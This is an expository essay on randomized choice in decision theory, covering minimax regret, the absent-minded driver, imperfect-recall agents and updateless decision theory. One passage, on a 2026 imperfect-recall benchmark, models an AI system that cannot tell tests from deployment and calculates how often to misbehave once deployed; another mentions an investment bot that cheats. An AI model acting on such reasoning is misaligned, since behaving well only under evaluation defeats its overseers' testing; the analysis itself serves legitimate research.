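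The formula always gives a share strictly between 0 and 1 when each of two actions might be the better one. Maximin mixes actions in fewer cases. Manski shows that it generally picks a single action if both actions have their worst results in the same state. That happens here, because *a* cures half in every state, so the state in which *b* is bad gives the lowest result for both. In the matching problem, the two actions have their worst results in different states, so maximin mixes them.

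Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity*, extended the result to a large class of problems in which welfare is not proportional to the number cured. Manski and two colleagues have also used minimax regret outside medicine, to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against climate damage. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has been able to rank the models reliably, so the three researchers treat each credible model as possibly correct.

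A well-known weakness of regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the planner must give everyone the same treatment. She picks *b*, whose maximum regret of 0.3 is below the 0.5 for *a*. Now add a treatment *c* that cures everyone in the state where *b* is bad and nobody in the state where *b* is good. The benchmark in the state where *b* is bad rises to 1, so the maximum regret of *b* rises to 0.8. The maximum regret is still 0.5 for *a*, and it is 1 for *c*. The planner switches from *b* to *a*, although she has learned nothing new about either. The maximin choice among single treatments would have stayed the same.

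### Splitting a population and tossing a coin

The planner's 62.5% can be either the share of people who receive *b* or the chance that one person receives it. The mathematics is the same, as Manski notes, but the two procedures can have very different results.

A planner who divides a group of 1,000 patients gives *b* to 625 of them, and her regret is certain to be 0.1875 whether *b* is good or bad. She could instead make one random draw for the whole group, giving everyone *b* with probability 0.625. Her expected regret would still be 0.1875, but her actual regret would be either 0.3 or 0 if *b* is bad, and either 0.5 or 0 if *b* is good. With only one patient, she cannot divide the group, so she can apply the fraction only by making a draw.

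A planner who dislikes large mistakes more than in proportion to their size will prefer to divide the group. If she squares her regret before taking the expectation, dividing the group scores about 0.035 in either state, while the single draw scores up to 0.094. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) analyses a case in which the data are useless and the two possible errors are equally large. Under expected regret, every rule that treats half the population on average is optimal, including one that uses the useless data to decide whether to treat everyone or no one. Under expected squared regret, the optimal rule ignores the data and treats exactly half the population.

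Dividing a group raises a fairness question because patients with the same condition receive different care. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms requiring "equal treatment of equals" often rule out such division. In the example, the requirement raises the lowest achievable maximum regret from 0.1875 to 0.3. A lottery that assigns each patient separately gives everyone the same chance of each treatment beforehand and, in a large group, comes close to the intended shares. When patients arrive over several years, dividing the group can also provide evidence about both treatments, whereas a single draw for everyone would provide none about the treatment not chosen. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses adaptive diversification, in which the planner treats successive groups and can revise the shares as results come in.

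### When a random decision strictly beats every deterministic one

The matching problem has only two actions, both chosen to favour tossing a coin. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, ask more generally when randomising can help an agent that has unlimited time to think and faces no opponent. Their agent minimises a risk measure, which assigns a number to each uncertain payoff, with lower numbers being better.

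When the agent knows the probability distribution, randomising cannot help if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, under the risk measure, a mixture is never less risky than the safer of its components. Expected utility meets this condition, as do many measures that banks and investors use, such as value-at-risk and mean-variance. The second is that the measure and the set of available options are both convex. The agent can then blend two options instead of randomising between them, and the blend is never riskier. For example, splitting money equally between two funds is never riskier than tossing a coin to choose one.

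Randomizing can help even when the distribution is known. In one of Delage and colleagues' examples, a manager must choose one of five projects. Her risk measure subtracts the expected value, in millions of dollars, from the average squared shortfall below that value. The best single project has a risk of −0.53. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% lowers the risk to −0.69, although each of those projects is worse on its own than the best one. The small chance of project 4 raises the expected value considerably and adds little to the average squared shortfall.

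The measure can rate one project as riskier than another even if the first always pays at least as much. This defect cannot fully explain why the measure favours randomising, because some measures without the defect do too.

Ambiguity makes the case for choosing at random much broader. Suppose the manager now wants the highest worst-case expected value, and each project's odds may be worse than they look. The total shift in the odds is limited, so they cannot be as bad as possible for every project at once. The best single project is worth only $0.50 million in the worst case. Choosing at random among projects 3, 4 and 5, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, is worth $1.48 million in the worst case, because a worsening of one project's odds matters only if the draw selects that project.

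Delage and colleagues prove that, for any agent that judges options by the worst distribution and whose risk measure meets a mild continuity condition, there is some decision problem in which a random choice strictly beats every deterministic one. Their proof uses an urn with balls of many colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour, loses $1 if the ball drawn matches it and wins $1 otherwise. Whichever colour she names, every ball might have it, so in the worst case she is certain to lose. If she picks one of *K* colours at random, she loses with probability 1/*K* whatever the urn contains. With enough colours, this is almost as good as receiving $1 for certain.

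By the theorem, such a problem exists for each agent, but the coin does not help in every problem. It does not help in the matching problem when the range is 0.55 to 0.7. Nor does it help an agent that has a convex risk measure and can already blend its options, so a planner who can divide her patients has no further use for a coin. The continuity condition also excludes an agent that considers only the worst possible outcome, including how the coin falls. In the matching problem, a fair coin guarantees 5 only in expectation. It is worth 0 to this agent because it may still choose the wrong letter.

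### Rules that do not look at the worst case

An agent with a credal set need not be so cautious. Under maximality, it prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. An option is permissible unless the agent prefers some available alternative to it. Isaac Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility of those available under at least one distribution in the set.

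*Should you go with your best guess?* defends maximality for agents whose evidence does not support exact probabilities. It accepts that maximality often permits a very wide range of actions, among which the agent can choose on other grounds, such as moral constraints. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the probability of state A lies between 0.2 and 0.7, maximality does not rank option A against option B, and raising A's payoff from 10 to 11 leaves them unranked, whereas a Bayesian who had been indifferent would switch to A.

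Now add a third action to the matching problem, action C, which pays 4 in both states.

| Option | Worth if P(A) = 0.2 | Worth if P(A) = 0.5 | Worth if P(A) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Action B** | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| **Action C** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Even mixture of A and B** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever the probability of state A, either A or B is worth at least 5, so C is never the best action and E-admissibility rules it out. But neither A nor B beats C under every distribution, because A is worse than C when state A is unlikely and B is worse than C when state A is likely. Maximality therefore permits C if the agent can choose only single actions. If the agent can also toss a fair coin between A and B, that option is worth 5 under every distribution, so maximality rules out C too.

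This follows from the minimax theorem. If C is never best, then under every distribution in the credal set some action is worth more than C. The largest margin over C varies with the distribution, but its minimum is positive because the set is closed and there are finitely many actions. By the theorem, some single mixture beats C by at least that minimum under every distribution. So with finitely many actions and every mixture available, an action that is best under no distribution is worse than some single mixture under all of them. The result does not cover ties. If C were worth 5, it would tie for best at a probability of one half, and no mixture of A and B would beat it under every distribution.

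An agent need not be especially worried about the worst case to use a coin this way. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that an agent should not choose an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. By this standard, the agent should not choose C, because the even mixture of A and B has an expected payoff of 5 in both states and C has a payoff of only 4. The agent doesn't have to toss the coin, though, since A and B are both still permissible.

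The argument assumes that the mixture is available. Contributors to an online forum debated this assumption in 2026, while discussing whether people who are clueless about the long-run effects of their actions can have any reason to prefer one action to another. The opening essay described a choice between saving 100 lives if some proposition is true, saving 100 if it is false, and saving one for certain. If the probability of the proposition could be almost anything, neither gamble beats the certain life under every distribution, but flipping a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability is. The essay concluded that it is wrong to choose any action that is best under no distribution, even if the agent cannot work out which mixture beats it.

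A critic replied that the better mixture must actually be among the agent's options. In a real decision, the mixture might spread tiny probabilities over a huge number of actions that nobody has listed. The essay's author answered that if someone remembers that a third option beats B but cannot recall what it was, choosing B still seems wrong. The critic found this example intuitively appealing but thought it relied on a fixed set of options that the person had once been able to see. If the agent cannot choose an option, it is hard to see why that option should count against the ones it can choose.

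The critic's point is weak in the matching problem, where the agent has a coin and knows both actions. It is stronger when nobody can specify the mixture. The theorem then shows that something better than C exists but doesn't identify it, and an agent that avoids C may choose another action that is also worse than some mixture. Another contributor objected even to the simple case, arguing that once the coin has selected A or B, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer that action to C.

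## The limited-memory view: randomise when situations look alike

An agent with limited memory can do strictly better by choosing at random when it has to act more than once in situations that look the same to it. A deterministic policy makes it do the same thing each time, so if success requires different actions on different occasions, randomising may be the only way to produce them. This can be true even if the agent knows every relevant probability and has unlimited time to calculate.

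### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

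He has two deterministic policies. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. Neither gets him home, because for that he must continue at one exit and leave at the other. If he instead continues with probability *c* each time he reaches an exit, his expected payoff is

4 × *c*(1 − *c*) + 1 × *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*².

Flipping a fair coin at each exit gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The best value of *c* is 2/3, which means he should exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. In nine typical trips, he takes the first exit three times, gets home twice and ends up at the motel four times, for a total payoff of 12.

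The Bayesian argument against randomising still applies to a mixed strategy. If the driver tosses a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", and then sticks to the result, he never gets home. If he chooses "always continue" with probability *w*, his expected payoff is *w*, which is at most 1. The behavioural strategy does better because he may toss the coin twice on one trip. His expected payoff then depends on the square of the probability *c*, so it is no longer a straight line between the payoffs of the two deterministic policies.

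So Kuhn's theorem fails for this driver. When memory is imperfect, drawing between plans at the start can produce results that a fresh toss at each choice cannot, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. It can draw between "A both times" and "B both times" at the start, but fresh tosses that sometimes gave each of these would also sometimes give A and then B. For the driver, fresh tosses lead home with probability 2/9, while no draw between plans ever does.

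Randomising can be strictly better for an agent that maximises expected utility only if the agent is absentminded, meaning that it can return to a situation without knowing that it has been there before. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat a proof of this that John Isbell published in 1957. An agent that is not absentminded uses its probabilities for each situation at most once. If its behaviour everywhere else is fixed, its expected payoff is therefore a weighted average over the actions available in that situation, and some single action does at least as well as the mixture. Replacing the mixture with that action in each situation in turn gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the randomised one. Conversely, wherever there is absentmindedness, some set of payoffs makes randomising strictly better, such as one that rewards only a route that needs different actions at two points the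 agent cannot tell apart.

A driver who could count exits would go home and earn 4. Without a count, the coin raises his payoff only from 1 to 4/3. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) rules out such absentmindedness by considering only games in which players know how many moves have been made.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by dividing the payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. The ratio for the driver is 3. The paper proves that when a single agent plays optimally, absentmindedness and chance events together account for the whole loss from forgetting.

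When other players are involved, better memory can make everyone worse off. In one example, an investment bot offers Alice a free trial and then asks for her money. A bot that cannot tell the trial from the real investment risks being caught if it cheats, so it cooperates throughout and Alice can trust it. A bot that remembers the trial is over will take the money, and Alice never invests because she foresees this.

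### The paradox at the exit

The driver has another problem if he reconsiders his plan when he reaches an exit. Suppose first that he has no coin and has decided always to continue. At an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while his plan is worth 1. He now wants to leave, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he reasons this way at every exit, he would have left at the first one. So this must be the first exit, and he should continue after all.

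The coin does not remove the problem. Over nine trips with *c* = 2/3, the driver arrives at the first exit nine times and at the second six times. Nine of his fifteen arrivals are at the first exit, so he gives it a probability of 3/5. If he now picks a new *c* for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff appears to be

0.6(4*c* − 3*c*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*c*) = 1.6 + 1.2*c* − 1.8*c*².

This is highest at *c* = 1/3. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3, twice what he planned, which seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who exits with probability 2/3 at every exit has an expected payoff of only 1 per trip.

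The calculation assumes that the driver followed the old plan at any earlier exit and will follow the new one from here on. But a driver who cannot tell the exits apart has no reason to think he reconsiders at only one of them. If he keeps adjusting his beliefs to fit each new plan, he settles on exiting with probability 5/9, the only plan he would never want to revise in this way. That plan is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

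Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. In their view, the driver at an exit can decide only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. He still assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, and assumes that he exits with probability 1/3 at the other exit.

| Action now | Worth at the first exit | Worth at the second exit | Expected payoff |
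|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| **Continue** | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing from the first exit is worth 2 because the driver then gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3. When he does not know which exit he is at, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, as is every mixture of them, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan.

The 1.6 is higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar because it is an average over arrivals at exits, so trips that pass the first exit count twice. Aumann, Hart and Perry explained this kind of shift in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A car leaves the road with probability one half at each of two identical exits. The passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that yields $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of that is 1/4 and the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger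 puts the chance at 1/3, and the ticket gains about $3.33 on average. Someone who buys at every exit makes $5 per trip on average, because they buy two tickets on trips that pass the first exit.

This resolution doesn't cover a driver who has no coin, because then no plan passes the test. If he plans to continue, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first exit, and continuing once would take him home. A forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* lists this among the drawbacks of the approach, and asks why the driver doesn't just remember or recompute the plan he made in the bar. The updateless view has him do this. Some commenters also rejected the 3/5 probability. One argued that "I am at the first exit and not the second" is not a proper event, since the driver may be at both on a single trip.

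In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to Aumann and his colleagues that the paradox is sharpest when the driver has no coin. They also asked why he should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he knows that identical circumstances may come up again. Other economists had reached the same plan by other routes. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa proposed that no situation should contain two decision points on the same path. His version has two agents, each equally likely to act first. Its only symmetric equilibrium is to exit with probability 1/3, but it also has an equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues, with an expected payoff of 2, which the driver in the original problem cannot achieve.

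Nearly everyone in this debate, including Piccione and Rubinstein, accepts that a driver who can commit to a plan in the bar should choose to exit with probability 1/3. They disagree about what justifies following the plan later. The argument from fixed behaviour shows that he has no reason to abandon it once he is on the road. But because of the tie, only the calculation in the bar gives him a reason to choose 1/3 over any other probability.

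### The best policy is locally optimal

The tie at 1.6 is an instance of a general result that the best policy is always locally optimal, meaning that the agent can never gain by changing its action on a single occasion while keeping to the policy on all others. The agent judges this using causal decision theory, which treats the current choice as affecting only the current occasion, and self-locating beliefs, which are probabilities for where it is in the problem. It weights each place by how often the policy leads there, as the driver did to get 3/5. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, credit the result to Oesterheld and Conitzer, building on Piccione and Rubinstein.

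The driver's case shows why. On each trip he arrives at the first exit once and at the second with probability *c*. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3*c* at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second. Weighted by arrivals, the total is

(4 − 3*c*) − 3*c* = 4 − 6*c*,

which is exactly the slope of his payoff 4*c* − 3*c*². If the total is positive at some *c* below 1, he could improve the plan by continuing slightly more often. If it is negative, he could improve it by exiting slightly more often. At the best plan it is zero, so a one-off change gains nothing. The same relation holds in any finite problem of this kind. The slope of a policy's value, as the agent makes an action more likely, equals the expected number of visits to the situation multiplied by the value of taking that action on one visit.

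The driver would drop the plan if he instead counted each trip once and divided it equally between the exits he reaches. His probability of being at the first exit would then be 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3. The same beliefs support the plan if he also assumes that whatever he does now he does at both exits, as evidential decision theory does. He went wrong in the first calculation by combining beliefs weighted by arrivals with the assumption that he could set his behaviour at both exits.

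Jessica Taylor proved a similar result in a 2016 post on memoryless environments, in which an agent acts on its current observation alone. *CDT EDT UDT*, a later forum post, notes that people sometimes shorten the result to "UDT=CDT+SIA". UDT is updateless decision theory, CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, which weights beliefs by number of occasions. This shorthand overstates the result, because many locally optimal policies are not the best overall.

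In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent earns 5 by choosing left, then right, then X, but cannot distinguish its first choice from its second. It can also choose centre, but then it earns nothing. The plan "centre, then X" is locally optimal because changing only one choice to left or right never earns the 5. The best policy is to toss a fair coin between left and right each time and then choose X, which earns 5/4 on average. The failure resembles that of two people who would both gain by switching to a better arrangement but would lose if only one of them switched.

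The result also assumes that the decision points divide into separate groups, and that the agent cannot tell apart the points within a group. This assumption fails for a driver who would recognise the first exit but, at the second, cannot tell which one he has reached. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is no longer locally optimal. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the local test to games with several forgetful players and show that strategies passing it always exist, although ordinary Nash equilibria in behavioural strategies may not.

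### Agents that forget by design

Engineers can have good reasons to build systems with the driver's problem, even though few people forget motorway exits within minutes. One of Tewolde and colleagues' examples is a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones and cannot communicate with its developers until the end of the day. A deterministic policy would show every user the same content, so the developers would learn very little. If the system randomises on each phone, different users see different content, and the developers can treat the day as an experiment.

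Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first set of benchmark problems for such agents. In one family, a developer tests an AI system in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well, and the system cannot tell a test from deployment. Using their payoffs, suppose the system gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed, 1 for behaving well once deployed, and nothing if it misbehaves in a test. If two tests always come first and it behaves well with probability *g*, it can expect

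*g*²[*g* + 10(1 − *g*)] = 10*g*² − 9*g*³.

This is the driver's problem with an extra exit. The best *g* is 20/27 (about 0.74), which has an expected value of 1.83, compared with 1 for always behaving well. The best *g* rises with the number of tests, and with nine or more the system does best to behave well every time.

In another family of problems, which resembles the game Battleship, the agent searches a grid for hidden groups and remembers its hits but forgets its misses. The agent represents a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and must delete what it learns about everyone else. After a miss, its memory is unchanged, so a deterministic policy would keep picking the same square until the game ended.

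Finding the best policy for problems like these is NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. The commercial solver Gurobi, which is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes, did so on only 28% of the 61 benchmark problems. Methods that look for locally optimal policies worked on far larger problems. The most successful were versions of regret matching, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds of the calculation.

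Local optimality was often good enough, since the local methods found the best policy in the problems where Gurobi finished and the main results give its value. In one larger random problem, though, the local methods typically stopped between 0.92 and 0.95, while Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00 before it ran out of time. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all the local methods settle on a policy that is arbitrarily bad compared with the best.

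### A learner with two memory states

Icard bases his second rationale for randomising on limited memory, and keeps it separate from the question of whether randomness makes hard computations easier.

His main example comes from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover in 1970 and 1971. A learner watches a coin and has to guess which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. Under the first, the coin lands heads 99% of the time, and under the second, 90%. The learner can remember only its current guess.

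The best deterministic learner starts by guessing the 99% coin and switches permanently to the 90% coin when it sees a tail. This works for a while, but even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. After 200 observations, a learner facing the 99% coin has only a 13% chance of still guessing correctly, while one facing the 90% coin is almost certain to be right. Its average accuracy falls from 68% after 100 observations to 57% after 200, and is barely better than chance by 500.

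The best randomised learner also changes to the second hypothesis when it sees a tail, but on each head after that it returns to the first with probability about 0.03. If the first hypothesis is true, it leaves the correct guess on about 1% of tosses and returns on about 3.3%, so in the long run it is right about 77% of the time. If the second is true, it moves to the correct guess on 10% of tosses and leaves it on about 3%, so it is again right about 77% of the time.

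No mixed strategy over deterministic two-state learners can match this, because each learner is close to chance after 500 observations and drawing one at random is no better. Icard reports that the same pattern holds for any finite number of memory states and hypotheses.

The gain from randomising can also be small. Icard imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs, each with a one-in-ten chance of a patrol officer. A ticket costs 20, and stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K*, because wear on the car compounds. A driver who can count should stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver with no memory of earlier signs can always stop, which costs 28.1, or always skip, which has an expected cost of 70. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the expected cost to 27.4. Compared with always stopping, randomising saves 0.7, which is most of the 1.0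 that memory would save.

His last example is a task that randomising makes possible when memory is limited. A restaurant owner wants to know how many different people visited in a year, but cannot keep a list. No deterministic method that uses much less memory than the list would need can guarantee even a rough answer for every sequence of visits. A randomised method can come close for every sequence.

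### Decision problems with hidden states

Machine learning researchers met the same issue in partially observed decision problems, usually called POMDPs. In these problems, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment whose state changes partly in response to its actions, and it sees only an observation that may be the same in several states. An agent that remembers its whole history never does strictly better by randomising, but one that acts only on its latest observation may do so.

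Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan argued in 1994 that an agent with limited memory can do better by randomising when situations look alike. Suppose there are two identical-looking rooms. In the left room, action A earns 1 and moves the agent to the right room, while action B loses 1 and leaves it where it is. In the right room the actions are reversed. An agent that always takes A earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every step. An agent that tosses a fair coin breaks even on average. An agent that remembers its last successful action can alternate, and soon earns 1 at every step. Multiplying all the payoffs by a large number makes the gaps between the coin-tossing agent and the other two as wide as one likes.

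Later researchers did not always need to randomise. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, from 1998, describes experiments in which a standard learning algorithm efficiently found the best deterministic memoryless policy for several of these problems. Such a policy can be adequate when the states that look alike require the same action.

In 2021 Dibya Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to agents that see their whole current state. An agent trained on a limited number of game levels, for example, may later face a new level and not know how it works. The identity of the level then acts as a hidden state. A memoryless agent with a deterministic policy may try something that fails, see the same screen again, and repeat the mistake indefinitely.

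Suppose an agent must keep guessing whether a picture shows a cat or a dog until it is right, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog. If it always guesses "cat", it has a 40% chance of never finishing. If it can't remember its earlier guesses, it does best to guess at random, choosing "cat" about 55% of the time, and needs about two guesses on average. An agent that remembers its first guess needs an average of only 1.4.

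In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that works in several environments, two of which look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there. They prove that any policy close to optimal in both must reach that point with different memory contents in each. An agent without memory can therefore do better in such cases by randomising than by acting deterministically, but it cannot come close to optimal performance in both environments.

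### Is a coin just another input?

One objection is that the coin is only an extra input. The forum post on the driver treats it this way, giving his decision procedure a random string and having it return "exit" for one third of the possible strings. For example, the driver might roll a die at each exit and leave on a 1 or a 2. This policy is deterministic because it assigns an action to each observation, which now includes the die roll. On this account, a driver with a die has a different and easier problem than a driver without one, so his gain is no argument for choosing at random. Similarly, Piccione and Rubinstein hold that rationality is always relative to a given set of alternatives, and they see no reason why that set must include random devices.

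The redescription is correct and helps explain what the die does. The driver needs an input that can differ between the two exits, but it doesn't have to be truly random. Icard mentions that the parity of a clock's second hand would work for some tasks. An input that carries information about the driver's position would be better. Suppose a lamp is red with probability 0.8 at the first exit and green with probability 0.8 at the second, independently. A driver who continues on red and leaves on green gets home with probability 0.64 and reaches the motel with probability 0.16, so his expected payoff is 2.72, about twice what he can expect with the die.

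The die carries no information about which exit the driver has reached, so it would be worthless to a Bayesian with perfect recall. It is worth 1/3 to the driver only because he cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit. He also has to roll it afresh at each exit. If he rolls it once in the bar and writes the number on his hand, he will read the same number at both exits, and he is back to a mixed strategy worth at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein have to rule out external memory aids, because a driver who could write on his hand could mark it as he passed the first exit and get home every time.

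## The updateless view: choose the whole policy before observing

An absent-minded driver who sticks to the plan he made at the bar is updateless. An updateless agent ranks policies by the value they had before its current observation, and keeps that ranking afterward. This makes no difference under the four conditions of the Bayesian argument, but it can make a large difference when somebody has predicted how the agent chooses.

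### When somebody predicts the policy

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

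An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own action as evidence about the prediction. It takes one box because it expects $990,000 from doing so and $11,000 from taking both.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a version in which the environment responds to the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box is then worth 10*p* and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, so for any fixed *p* the second action is better by 5. But the policy as a whole is worth

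*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. Raising *p* by 0.1 costs the agent 0.5 in transparent boxes left behind and gains it 1 from a fuller opaque box.

A coin does not help in Newcomb's problem, but it does in Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and a man will die if he is in the same city. Death has predicted the man's policy and will go wherever he expects to find him. If the man's policy is certain to send him to one city, he has no chance of surviving. If he tosses a fair coin that Death cannot foresee, he survives with probability one half. More generally, if he stays in Damascus with probability *q*, Death goes there with probability *q* too, and the man's chance of survival is

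*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

This is a curve, like the driver's payoff, because *q* counts twice, once in the man's own move and once in Death's. The Bayesian argument against coins works only if the payoff is a straight line. The coin also helps the man only if Death knows the odds but can't foresee how it will land. Otherwise Death would be waiting in the right city every time. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem assume a predictor who foresees the action itself. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, since somebody with a program's source code may know its probabilities without knowing each draw.

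### Counterfactual mugging

In both problems the agent acts before it learns anything about the state. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in an online post in 2009, is harder to accept because the agent already knows the outcome when it chooses. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

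Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now the coin lands tails. An agent that conditions on this gives heads a probability of zero, so paying looks like a pure loss of $100. Causal and evidential decision theory both lead it to refuse. The predictor can foresee this, so the same agent would have received nothing on heads.

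Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed the rule now called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai modeled the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that may run the agent, or something equivalent to it, in several places. The agent works out how the whole world program would run for each possible output, then chooses the output with the best expected result under its original probabilities.

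The mugging becomes a short program with two branches. The tails branch runs the agent on the input "the coin landed tails", and the heads branch runs the predictor's forecast of what the agent does on that input. The agent's output therefore affects both branches. The agent keeps the heads branch in its calculation even after seeing tails, so it weighs a loss of $100 against a gain of $10,000 and pays.

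The rule also reproduces ordinary learning where learning is useful. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, it states the probability of red, aiming for the highest average score under a logarithmic rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball this is 4/9, the same probability a Bayesian would give after conditioning on that draw, although the agent chose its policy without conditioning.

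### What an agent that conditions cannot do

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turn this into a general argument. An agent that selects policies can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, because one of its available policies does that. The reverse isn't always possible, since an agent that conditions will refuse to pay after tails even though, before the toss, it would have preferred to be an agent that pays.

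Their own example is a blackmailer who can predict the agent's behaviour from its source code. He has a computer virus that, once released, will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Paying is cheaper once the virus is out, so an agent that decides after seeing the release pays, and the blackmailer, who predicts this, releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never faces the demand, because he predicts the refusal and doesn't release it.

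The argument proves that the best policy is worth at least as much ex ante as the policy of an agent that conditions on what it observes, but not that an agent looking at tails should still care about ex ante value. After tails, an agent that refuses to pay has $100 more than one that pays, and neither will receive the money paid out on heads. Soares and Fallenstein write from the standpoint of somebody designing an agent before it meets any of these problems. Ex ante value is clearly the right standard for a designer, but the agent itself may not share the designer's standpoint.

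Philosophers disagree about whether being unable to make binding promises excuses a bad result. Anyone who could sign a contract before the toss would agree to pay on tails. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed other cases in which standard decision theory leads an agent to disaster through a sequence of choices. They held that this does not count against a decision rule if the disaster happens only to agents that cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. If he is right, a defender of conditioning cannot dismiss the $4,950 simply because nobody offered a contract. Philosophers separately debate resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan even when no predictor is involved.

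### Dai's two copies

Dai's original rule chose the best output for the input the agent had actually received. In February 2010, Dai published an example where this fails. Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One has been told that it is number 1, and the other that it is number 2. Each chooses A or B, and each receives $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 considers what to return on the input "1". The better choice depends on what the program returns on the input "2", which is a separate question. If copy 1 thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose A or B, each option has an expected value of $5. Copy 2 is in the same position. Since they run the same program, they may well break the tie in the same way and receive nothing.

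The revised agent puts its number aside at first and compares every map from numbers to choices.

| Map | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both A** | A | A | $0 |
| **1 to A, 2 to B** | A | B | $10 |
| **1 to B, 2 to A** | B | A | $10 |
| **Both B** | B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for best, but this tie is harmless. The comparison doesn't use the number, so both copies make the same calculation, break the tie in the same way and arrive at the same map. Each then looks up its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

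EU(*f*) = Σ_E M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

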